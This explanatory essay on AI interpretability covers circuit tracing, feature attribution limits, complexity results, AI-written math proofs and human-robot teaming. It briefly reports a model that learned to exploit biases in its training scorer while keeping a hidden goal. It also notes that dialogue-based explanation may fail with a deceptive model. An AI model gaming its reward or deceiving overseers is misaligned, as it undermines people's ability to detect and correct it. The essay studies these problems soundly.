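- Is a ward on corridor B resting?
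- If not, are there over three more people in A than in B? If so, take B. Otherwise, take A.
- If a ward is resting, are there over nine more people in A than in B? If so, take B. Otherwise, take A.

With this chart, the porter could predict every trip. The chart would be less helpful for predicting the effect of a new weight, since counting each person as 0.7 points would lower the thresholds from 3 and 9 people to about 2.1 and 6.4.

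The chart stops working when the tree grows. If every path through it has d yes-or-no questions, the tree can have up to

2^d endings

A full tree of yes-or-no questions has 4 endings when it is two questions deep, 1,024 at ten and more than a million at twenty. The porter could still follow the path for one trip by answering twenty questions, so even a huge tree can explain a single action. But she couldn't keep the whole tree in mind or see which branches matter. The tree's size also depends on the form of its questions. If each question could cover the crowd in only one corridor, the tree would need a separate branch for each number of people in corridor B, although the policy would be the same.

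The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use readable models wherever a mistake could do serious harm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of training a complicated model and then building a simpler one to explain it. The simpler model can't match the original in every case, or nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original on 90 per cent of cases, its explanations are wrong for the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

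One of her examples is a model, found by a program, that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. Its three rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that may use more than 130 pieces of information and whose formula is secret. The rules may still be unfair, but a judge can see that age and sex affect the prediction and object to their use.

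Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models perform worse. She argues that they often perform about as well as other models when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of offences. She also argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her evidence is weaker for images. She points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, but these networks still contain many weights that nobody can read.

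For language and complex games, the objection is much stronger. Nobody has produced a small tree that can write software or play chess as well as the best neural networks. An engineer could still combine the two approaches in the delivery robot by using a network to count people in the camera image and a short formula to choose the corridor. The porter would understand the choice of route completely, but not why the network sometimes counts a trolley as a person.

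Some researchers now design statistical models to be read by software instead of people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a system that searches for models a language model can interpret easily. Language models also grade how readable the results are, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well these tests measure readability for people. An agent might therefore be able to work with a model that its human collaborator can't follow.

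### Tracing one answer through a network

When the policy is a large network, researchers have to reconstruct parts of it from the activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They used circuit tracing to look for the chain of internal steps that leads from a prompt to an answer.

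Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in its training text that it skips the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues investigated this as follows:

1. **They built a more readable substitute.** Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million artificial units, called features, do the work of the neurons. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas.
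2. **They fitted it to the prompt.** The substitute doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, so they added the difference back in as error terms, which they can't interpret. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without trying to explain them.
3. **They drew a graph.** A program calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer, then removed those that contributed little. The result is an attribution graph.
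4. **They labelled the features.** They looked at texts that activate each feature, gave it a name and grouped related features by hand, for example under "Texas" or "say a capital".
5. **They followed the paths.** The Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". A second path ran straight from Dallas to Austin. The model was doing both at once, working out the answer and using a shortcut.
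6. **They tested the result on the original model.** When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it continued with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with the same prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

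The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, not Claude. Some of the predicted effects inside the network follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to Sacramento.

The researchers could predict the effect of a change, so by the second test above they understood something about this answer. But a graph of one answer is an action-level explanation. For deep understanding, they need to find mechanisms that recur in many situations.

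Researchers found that, in conversations, features for "can't answer the question" seem to be active by default, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. But in one example, the model recognized a researcher's name, wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of the researcher's papers, and made up an answer. Someone who knows about this mechanism can predict that the model may be more likely to invent facts about people it has heard of but knows little about. That prediction applies to new questions, so knowing the mechanism comes much closer to deep understanding than knowing the Dallas graph does.

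### How much circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also found that the model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it, but they saw features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the method failed to detect the plan.

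Their most consistent finding was how complicated the model's processing is, even for simple prompts. Describing it faithfully would apparently require an overwhelmingly large graph. For the simplified diagrams in their paper, a program pruned the graph and people grouped its parts.

The work is also slow. Someone with experience can spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking it takes longer. Each graph explains the choice of only one word or part of a word, so at an hour per graph, a 500-word message would take at least 500 hours to trace in full. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi, 2026) raises a more basic problem with existing interpretability methods. Researchers developed them mainly for models that don't act in a changing environment, whereas an agent's decisions build on one another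 and depend on what its tools returned earlier.

### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete explanation of a network. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for an ambitious programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Developers can test a model's behaviour only in situations they think of, whereas examining the network might reveal a problem that their tests all miss. He wanted researchers to be able to detect most problems this way by 2027.

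Lindsey and colleagues offer some support for this hope. They examined a model that had learned to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation, even when the topic was unrelated. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. They warn that their method would quite likely miss an important problem in another model, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

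In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, another way of splitting activations into readable features. They were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. In December the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering. It would now start with a specific safety problem, choose a task on which it could measure progress, and try simple methods first.

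Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which almost all connections have a weight of zero. In these models, the circuit for a simple task, like closing a quotation mark in computer code, is small enough for a person to follow. But these models take far more computing power to train than ordinary models with the same ability.

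The pragmatic approach can give a collaborator a useful warning without deep understanding. A classifier might tell a nurse that the robot's planning model is probably ignoring an instruction, but not what the robot will do next. The ambitious approach could predict that if it succeeded, but it hadn't succeeded for any leading model by late 2026. Anthropic's July 2026 work on the J-space covers only the small part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in December 2026, the mathematician Tsimerman still starts from the lack of such an understanding and looks to mathematics for a more rigorous understanding.

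### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

A system that outperforms people could teach them some of what it has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever learns it to solve a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find advanced ones, they used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

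v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

z stands for the activations, and the product measures how strongly they point in the direction v. Among the directions that met this condition, the program selected one whose entries were mostly zero, to limit irrelevant information.

Few candidate concepts were suitable for teaching. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and checked whether it did better on new ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept only those that fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

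Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, which puts them among the world's best players. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

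| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, where the opponent could be tempted to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This left the opponent's pawn as a weakness. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. The same player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

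All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle out of 16. No comparison group practised with ordinary puzzles, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty from the old ones. Schut and colleagues noticed that the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, perhaps because they trusted their usual principles more.

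The study used a real test of understanding, since the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's choice in positions they hadn't seen. Each learned three or four ideas, not AlphaZero's whole policy. They were also unusually well prepared. A beginner who saw the same calculations would probably not recognize what the positions had in common.

### Interpretability through dialogue

AlphaZero couldn't answer questions, so the grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples. A language model could adapt its teaching to the person. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose an approach in which the model works out what its user knows and uses this to help the user understand the model. It would choose what to explain next based on the user's questions and mistakes. One aim of the proposal, which Kim developed after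 also working on the AlphaZero study, is to help people learn concepts that no human has discovered.

With the delivery robot, the porter might start such a conversation by predicting that the robot will take corridor B in the afternoon because corridor A is crowded. The planning model would reply that she has left out the resting ward, then give her another case to predict. This would take far less of her time than reading a thousand-branch tree.

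Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method sacrifices completeness to allow interaction. It also depends on a cooperative model, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work where the model might be deceptive. Even an honest model can be wrong about itself, as the experiments with injected concepts showed. The porter might then learn a coherent set of rules that the robot doesn't follow.

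The approach is difficult to evaluate because the user's replies shape the explanation. Two porters could have different conversations with the same model and end up with different mental models. An evaluator could test each porter afterwards on trips the conversation didn't cover, and compare her predictions with the robot's recorded choices rather than with the model's account of them. This would measure whether the conversation worked, but not which part of it helped.

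### Understanding the system or understanding what it found

Learning about a subject from an AI system is different from learning how the system works. A grandmaster who learned the bishop manoeuvre understands a chess idea but may still know very little about how AlphaZero's network and search arrived at it. The researchers who traced the Dallas prompt learned something about Claude but nothing new about Texas. People need these two kinds of knowledge for different purposes, but advice on how to make AI systems understandable often mixes them up.

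In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

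Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on whether anyone finds the argument convincing.

One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had yet understood it or almost any of the other results.

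His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She told him that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics and was impossible to follow without AI's help. It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply, and its central construction was unlike anything she knew. When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state what one component of the proof achieved, it put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

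Moshkovitz was using dialogue much as Kim and colleagues propose, but to understand the proof rather than the model that wrote it. Her task was easier in one respect, because she could check each of Astra's explanations against the written proof, while a porter who asks a model about its own decisions has no such text to check the answers against.

An even more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he had found with Claude's help. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he provided about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof. The organization that develops Lean ran its checker and expressed full confidence in the result. No one could read the code in a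 lifetime of ordinary work, let alone explain why the hypothesis is true.

### What a formal check leaves open

A Lean certificate is much stronger evidence than a model's own claim to have solved a problem. But someone still has to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about, because if the code defines a term incorrectly, Lean's checker may confirm a theorem about something else. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that Leo de Moura, who developed Lean, called this check a continuing human responsibility at the symposium in the spring.

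The certificate may also be for a different argument from the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code didn't correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. A mathematician studying the paper might therefore be trying to understand an argument that nobody had checked.

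Many of the October manuscripts had no certificate. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative as saying that about half of the results had not been fully verified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. For manuscripts without a certificate, human understanding would be a way to find mistakes as well as a goal in itself.

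The release also gave outsiders little insight into the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results, but not the prompts. Someone could master one of the proofs and still be unable to predict which problem the model would solve next or where it would make an error.

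### How mathematicians responded

The results impressed even some critics of the company's methods. One of the papers makes progress towards the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would instantly receive a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

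DeMillo and Lipton (2026) gave this criticism a theoretical basis in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read, criticize and generalize it, and use it in their own work. They think machine proofs that skip this process are of little use, and that hundreds of them at once use up the limited attention mathematicians have for finding the good ones.

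Their argument is convincing about attention but less so about value. A correct proof settles whether a statement is true, and people can start to build on the result before they understand why it is true. Aaronson agrees that human understanding should remain central, but he thinks anyone is entitled to solve an open problem. He expects that if experts understand the new ideas in the papers, they will find many more uses for those ideas.

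People also disagree about whether a certificate gives a person knowledge. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He would say that he knows a result only after studying the proof and convincing himself. The checker's authority may be enough for an engineer who only needs to rely on a theorem, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the proof to another problem needs to know how it works.

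Terence Tao, another winner of the Fields Medal, said at the spring symposium that the right measure of a proof was "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", The Stanford Daily reports. A speaker can memorize the talk, but listeners will ask about cases it didn't cover, such as what happens without one of the assumptions or whether the argument works in another dimension. The speaker then has to work out the answer, much as the porter has to predict the effect of a new weight.

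Tao calls the work that leads up to such a talk "proof digestion", which means simplifying a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it with earlier and future research. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted took a similar view of the October release. It described publication as only a first step in human understanding, in a statement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for this work, but only a limited number of people can do it. Even Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, needed a machine's help to begin.

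## Mathematical limits on explanation

More time and better teaching can help a person understand a difficult system, but they cannot remove some mathematical obstacles. Researchers have proved that a program may take too long to find a short reason for a decision, and that some popular methods give the same explanation for systems that behave in opposite ways. Each proof assumes an exact definition of an explanation, so its practical importance depends on whether that definition fits what a collaborator needs.

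### The smallest set of facts that settles a choice

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between corridors A and B using three yes-or-no facts: whether A is closed, whether A is crowded, and whether a ward on B is resting. It takes B if A is closed, or if A is crowded and no ward on B is resting. Otherwise it takes A.

This morning corridor A is open but crowded, and no ward is resting, so the robot takes B. The crowd and the absence of a resting ward are together enough to determine this choice, because given both, the robot would take B whether A was open or closed. Neither fact is enough alone, because the robot would take A if a ward were resting or if A were empty.

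Computer scientists call such a set of facts a sufficient reason. For a policy M and an input x, a set S of facts is a sufficient reason if

M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S

The complete input always meets this condition, so it is more useful to look for the smallest set S that does, called a minimum sufficient reason.

The next day corridor A is both crowded and closed. Now the closure alone is a sufficient reason. The crowd and the absence of a resting ward are still sufficient together, and neither fact can be dropped, but this reason is twice as long. A program that removes facts until it can't remove any more might end with the longer reason and miss the shorter one.

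### How long it takes to find the smallest reason

A program can test every set when there are only three facts, but 100 facts form 2^100 sets, or about 10^30, and testing even one may mean trying a vast number of combinations of the other facts. A clever method might avoid most of this work, and complexity theory studies when such methods exist.

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For a problem in the class NP, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may have no fast way to find one. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists for them. coNP-complete problems are similarly hard, but for these a program can quickly check a counterexample instead of a solution. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems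 are probably harder still, and the counts required by #P-complete problems are probably even harder to compute.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare decision trees, linear models and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
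|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k facts alter the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many inputs give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

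A linear model adds up a weight for each fact and compares the total with a threshold. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, a program can rank the facts by how strongly they support it, then take them in that order until the remaining facts can no longer change it. A neural network has no such ranking, because the effect of one fact may depend on all the others.

A path through a decision tree can include unnecessary facts, even though people usually regard these trees as easy to read. An engineer could draw the three-fact rule as a tree that tests whether A is closed, then whether it is crowded, and finally whether a ward is resting. This morning's path includes all three answers, but the robot would have taken B even if A had been closed, so the path is a correct reason with one unnecessary fact, that A was open. In a large tree, the path may contain dozens of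 unnecessary facts, and finding the smallest reason is NP-complete.

These results describe how the work grows in the hardest cases, so a particular tree may still be easy to explain. The ranking also depends on the question. Linear models are easier than trees when a program looks for the smallest reason, but harder when it counts inputs. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure of interpretability is definitive. Under their definition, a reason must also hold for every combination of facts, including ones that never occur in the hospital.

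A porter who wants to understand the robot's behavior as a whole might ask which facts always determine its choice, whatever values those facts take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that checking a proposed answer is coNP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in coNP) even for linear models. For a single decision by such a model, the same check takes polynomial time, so checking an explanation of a whole policy can be hard even when checking an explanation of one action is easy.

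### The cost of finding a circuit

Researchers who try to explain a network from the inside face similar computational difficulties. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied sufficient circuits, which are sets of connected neurons that reproduce the network's output with all the others switched off. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit below a given size exists is NP-complete if the circuit has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for all inputs. They argue that this gap in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can match the network on every test example and still go wrong on other inputs.

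Other questions take much less computation to answer. A program needs only polynomial time to find all the neurons that respond strongly to examples of one concept and weakly to examples of another. It can also find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works by itself and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. A simple way to find one is to switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The remaining neurons reproduce the output, but thousands of them may be unnecessary.

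According to Adolfi and colleagues, a well-known automatic method for finding circuits works in much the same way: it removes components one at a time, whenever removing one has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard version of the problem. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

The proofs cover simple layered networks. Language models contain such networks as components, so searching for circuits among their neurons is difficult in the same way. Circuit tracing uses features instead of single neurons and doesn't look for the smallest sufficient set, so the proofs don't apply to it directly.

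### Shortcuts and easier designs

A problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable in most cases engineers meet. Adolfi and colleagues show that a program can efficiently translate the one-input circuit problem into a standard logic problem that existing software solves reasonably well in practice. They also accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the problem easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

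An approximate answer might be good enough too. A porter loses little if the robot gives her three facts when two would have done. But it's hard to know how far an answer is from the best one. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation for the hard versions of the sufficient circuit problem and proved that none is available under standard assumptions. A fast program may still find a good circuit, but it can't guarantee that the circuit is close to the smallest.

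Designers can also choose systems that are easier to explain, such as a linear model or a network with fewer layers. Barceló and colleagues prove, under a further standard assumption, that finding the smallest change that would alter the output is easier for a restricted type of network with 6 layers than for one with 36. But fewer layers don't make circuits easier to find. Research continues on guarantees for particular designs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that process each input separately and add up the results, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers automatic circuit discovery.

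### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the current input with a baseline, which may be a single reference case or a whole set of data. Both have a property called completeness:

sum of all attributions = output now − average output on the baseline

These attribution methods are also linear in a technical sense. If a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

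Suppose a network gives corridor A a penalty that depends only on the number of people there. There are eight people now, and the baseline is an empty corridor. With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution: it is the penalty for eight people minus the penalty for none. Here are three networks the hospital might have:

| People in corridor A | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
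| None (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight (now) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Nine | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Attribution to the crowd | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Network 1 adds half a point for each person. Network 2 adds a point for each of the first six people and subtracts a point for each one after that, perhaps because the largest groups in its training data were ward rounds that moved aside. For a crowd of eight, the attribution is 4 points in both networks, but a ninth person would raise the penalty in Network 1 and lower it in Network 2. Network 3 ignores the first eight people and adds a point for each one after that. Its attribution for the same crowd is zero, so a porter might conclude that the crowd doesn't matter, even though a ninth person would raise the penalty.

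Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such examples are unavoidable. Take any behaviour near the current input and any attribution value. If the possible models are varied enough, one of them has both. It follows that nobody can reliably use an attribution to tell whether increasing an input will raise or lower the output. For any test that looks only at the attribution,

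worst success rate on rising models + worst success rate on falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves the same total, with a half on each side.

The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include inputs some distance from the current one, and the class of models must be rich enough to include functions whose slope changes between the current input and those others. Moderately complex neural networks meet the second condition. Attributions give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

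Trained networks could still behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at whether an input feature raised the output or affected it at all. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour close to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

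Asking a specific question and running the model again gets around the theorem. For example, the robot's software can change the number of people from eight to nine and recalculate the penalty. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, provided its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method isn't practical for every question.

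*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that credit groups of inputs. None of this affects reward decomposition, because the robot actually adds up the parts to choose its action.

### Several accounts that fit the same network

More than one explanation of a network's internal steps can pass every test. Suppose a robot's network switches on a warning light when exactly one of two doors is open. It might work out whether at least one door is open and whether both are, then combine the answers. Or it might work out whether only the left door is open and whether only the right one is. Both methods give the correct result in all four cases, but they use different intermediate steps.

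Researchers use a test called causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a trained network uses, because no engineer wrote one that they could look up. They propose an algorithm, look for activations that correspond to each of its steps, and replace those activations with ones from a different input. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's would under the same replacement, they conclude that the network carries out that algorithm.

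*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that many different algorithms can pass this test on the same network, and proves a stronger result. The test requires a map, a function that translates between activations and the algorithm's steps. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations.

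They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a complicated map, the untrained models matched the proposed algorithm in 100 per cent of the replacements. An untrained model's activations still contain the sentence in scrambled form, so a powerful map can unscramble it and compute the answer itself.

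The theorem doesn't hold for linear maps, which most researchers use. But there is strong evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. One of their results suggests that a map's complexity is itself informative, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed.

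Non-uniqueness matters more to an engineer than to a porter. The porter can use either of two accounts that give the same predictions for every trip, but an engineer who wants to remove one step from the network needs to know whether that step exists. Non-uniqueness also makes faithfulness harder to define, because several accounts could each seem to name the factors that produced the behaviour.

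### Why a short account leaves something out

A person can take in only a short account of a system, and simple counting shows what this costs. A robot that chooses between two corridors on the basis of n yes-or-no facts has 2^n possible situations and therefore

2^(2^n) possible policies

With three facts there are 8 situations and 256 policies. With 15 facts there are 32,768 situations and 2^32,768 policies. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits (zeros and ones), so there are only about 2^24,000 different pages. Almost all of the policies with 15 facts therefore have no page that describes them exactly, and any one-page account of them must leave out some situations or get them wrong.

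In most of these policies, the robot's choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in another, so no hospital would want them. The delivery robot's cost formula covers far more than 32,768 situations in a single line, because the same few considerations apply to all of them. The counting argument therefore proves that some policies have no short exact description, but it doesn't prove that any useful policy is among them.

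A large language model probably has no exact description short enough for a person to read, because its behaviour reflects an enormous number of separate facts and habits of language. This is a judgement that hasn't been proved. No program can compute the length of the shortest description for every case, so nobody can settle the question by calculation alone.

A system without a short description may still make decisions that have short explanations. For example, "Corridor A is closed" can be a sufficient reason for taking corridor B even if the rest of the policy can't be described briefly.

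### Is advanced AI unexplainable?

Yampolskiy (2019) draws a much stronger conclusion in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He uses incomprehensibility to mean that no human could completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions. He excludes simple systems in restricted settings, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

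His main argument treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model, which has to be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He represents each combination of model and data as a number and notes that some numbers can't be compressed without loss. However, the proof concerns numbers in general, and a trained model is not a random number. He would also need to show that the information relevant to a particular decision is incompressible, which doesn't follow from the whole model being incompressible.

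Yampolskiy's example is a network that assesses loan applications from 100 facts about the applicant. He says that explaining a refusal by the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. That is sometimes right, but if the two facts form a sufficient reason, meaning that no change to the other 98 could have altered the decision, the short explanation is exact. The main difficulty is that a program may be unable to find a sufficient reason, or the smallest one may contain 60 facts.

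Yampolskiy considers whether a system could restrict itself to decisions that it can explain. He objects that it would not make the best decision. This is true only when the best decision has no short explanation. Even then, people in many settings might accept a slightly worse decision that they can check.

He explains incomprehensibility by comparing an ideal explanation to a proof that a decision is correct. A chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other proofs are too long for anyone to follow. The 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis illustrate his point, although people may find a shorter proof.

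Two of his other arguments are weaker. He suggests that no person could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, but IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how difficult an idea is. He also argues that a human mind has a limited number of states and so can't fully understand a mind with more. But a child who has learned to add can work out sums she has never seen, without a separate mental state for each one.

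The mathematical arguments support only the narrower claim that people will probably never have a complete and exact account of everything a very complex system might do. People may still be able to understand its important decisions and predict its behaviour in the situations where they work with it.

Yampolskiy applies the same standard to people. He describes them as black boxes who can't explain how they recognize a face and who make up reasons for actions they have already taken. He sees this as support for a universal limit on complex minds. The comparison also suggests that his standard is too strict for deciding whom to work with, since hospitals employ nurses and porters who would fail it, and demanding a complete account only from robots would be a double standard.

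This reply has limits. A hospital trusts a nurse partly because of her training and record, and partly because her colleagues can guess from their own experience how she is likely to think and where she might make a mistake. A network can make mistakes that no person would, so the same guesses may fail. It can also be reasonable to ask more of a machine, because an engineer can rerun its choices with one thing changed.

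## When more explanation stops helping the team

Reading an explanation takes time and attention that a person working with a robot also needs for her own job. A longer explanation can therefore slow the team down even if it is accurate. Researchers have tested this by giving people different amounts of explanation and measuring how well they worked with the system.

### Building a house with a robot

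Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, ran two experiments in Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and build with them. A person and a software-controlled robot had to build a four-level house from 89 parts, which only the person could place. The robot chopped wood, mined stone, made tools and planks, and left its surplus in a chest for the person to use.

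The robot's policy consisted of two decision trees. The robot used one to infer what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and the other to choose its own next job based on that. Each tree was only two questions deep and had four leaves. The robot used five versions of the job-choosing tree in turn as the house went up.

Paleja and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with none. The first was a state-level explanation, a status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood". The second showed the robot's decision trees with the current path highlighted. The status phrase was the end of that path, so people who saw the trees got both the phrase and the robot's decision rule.

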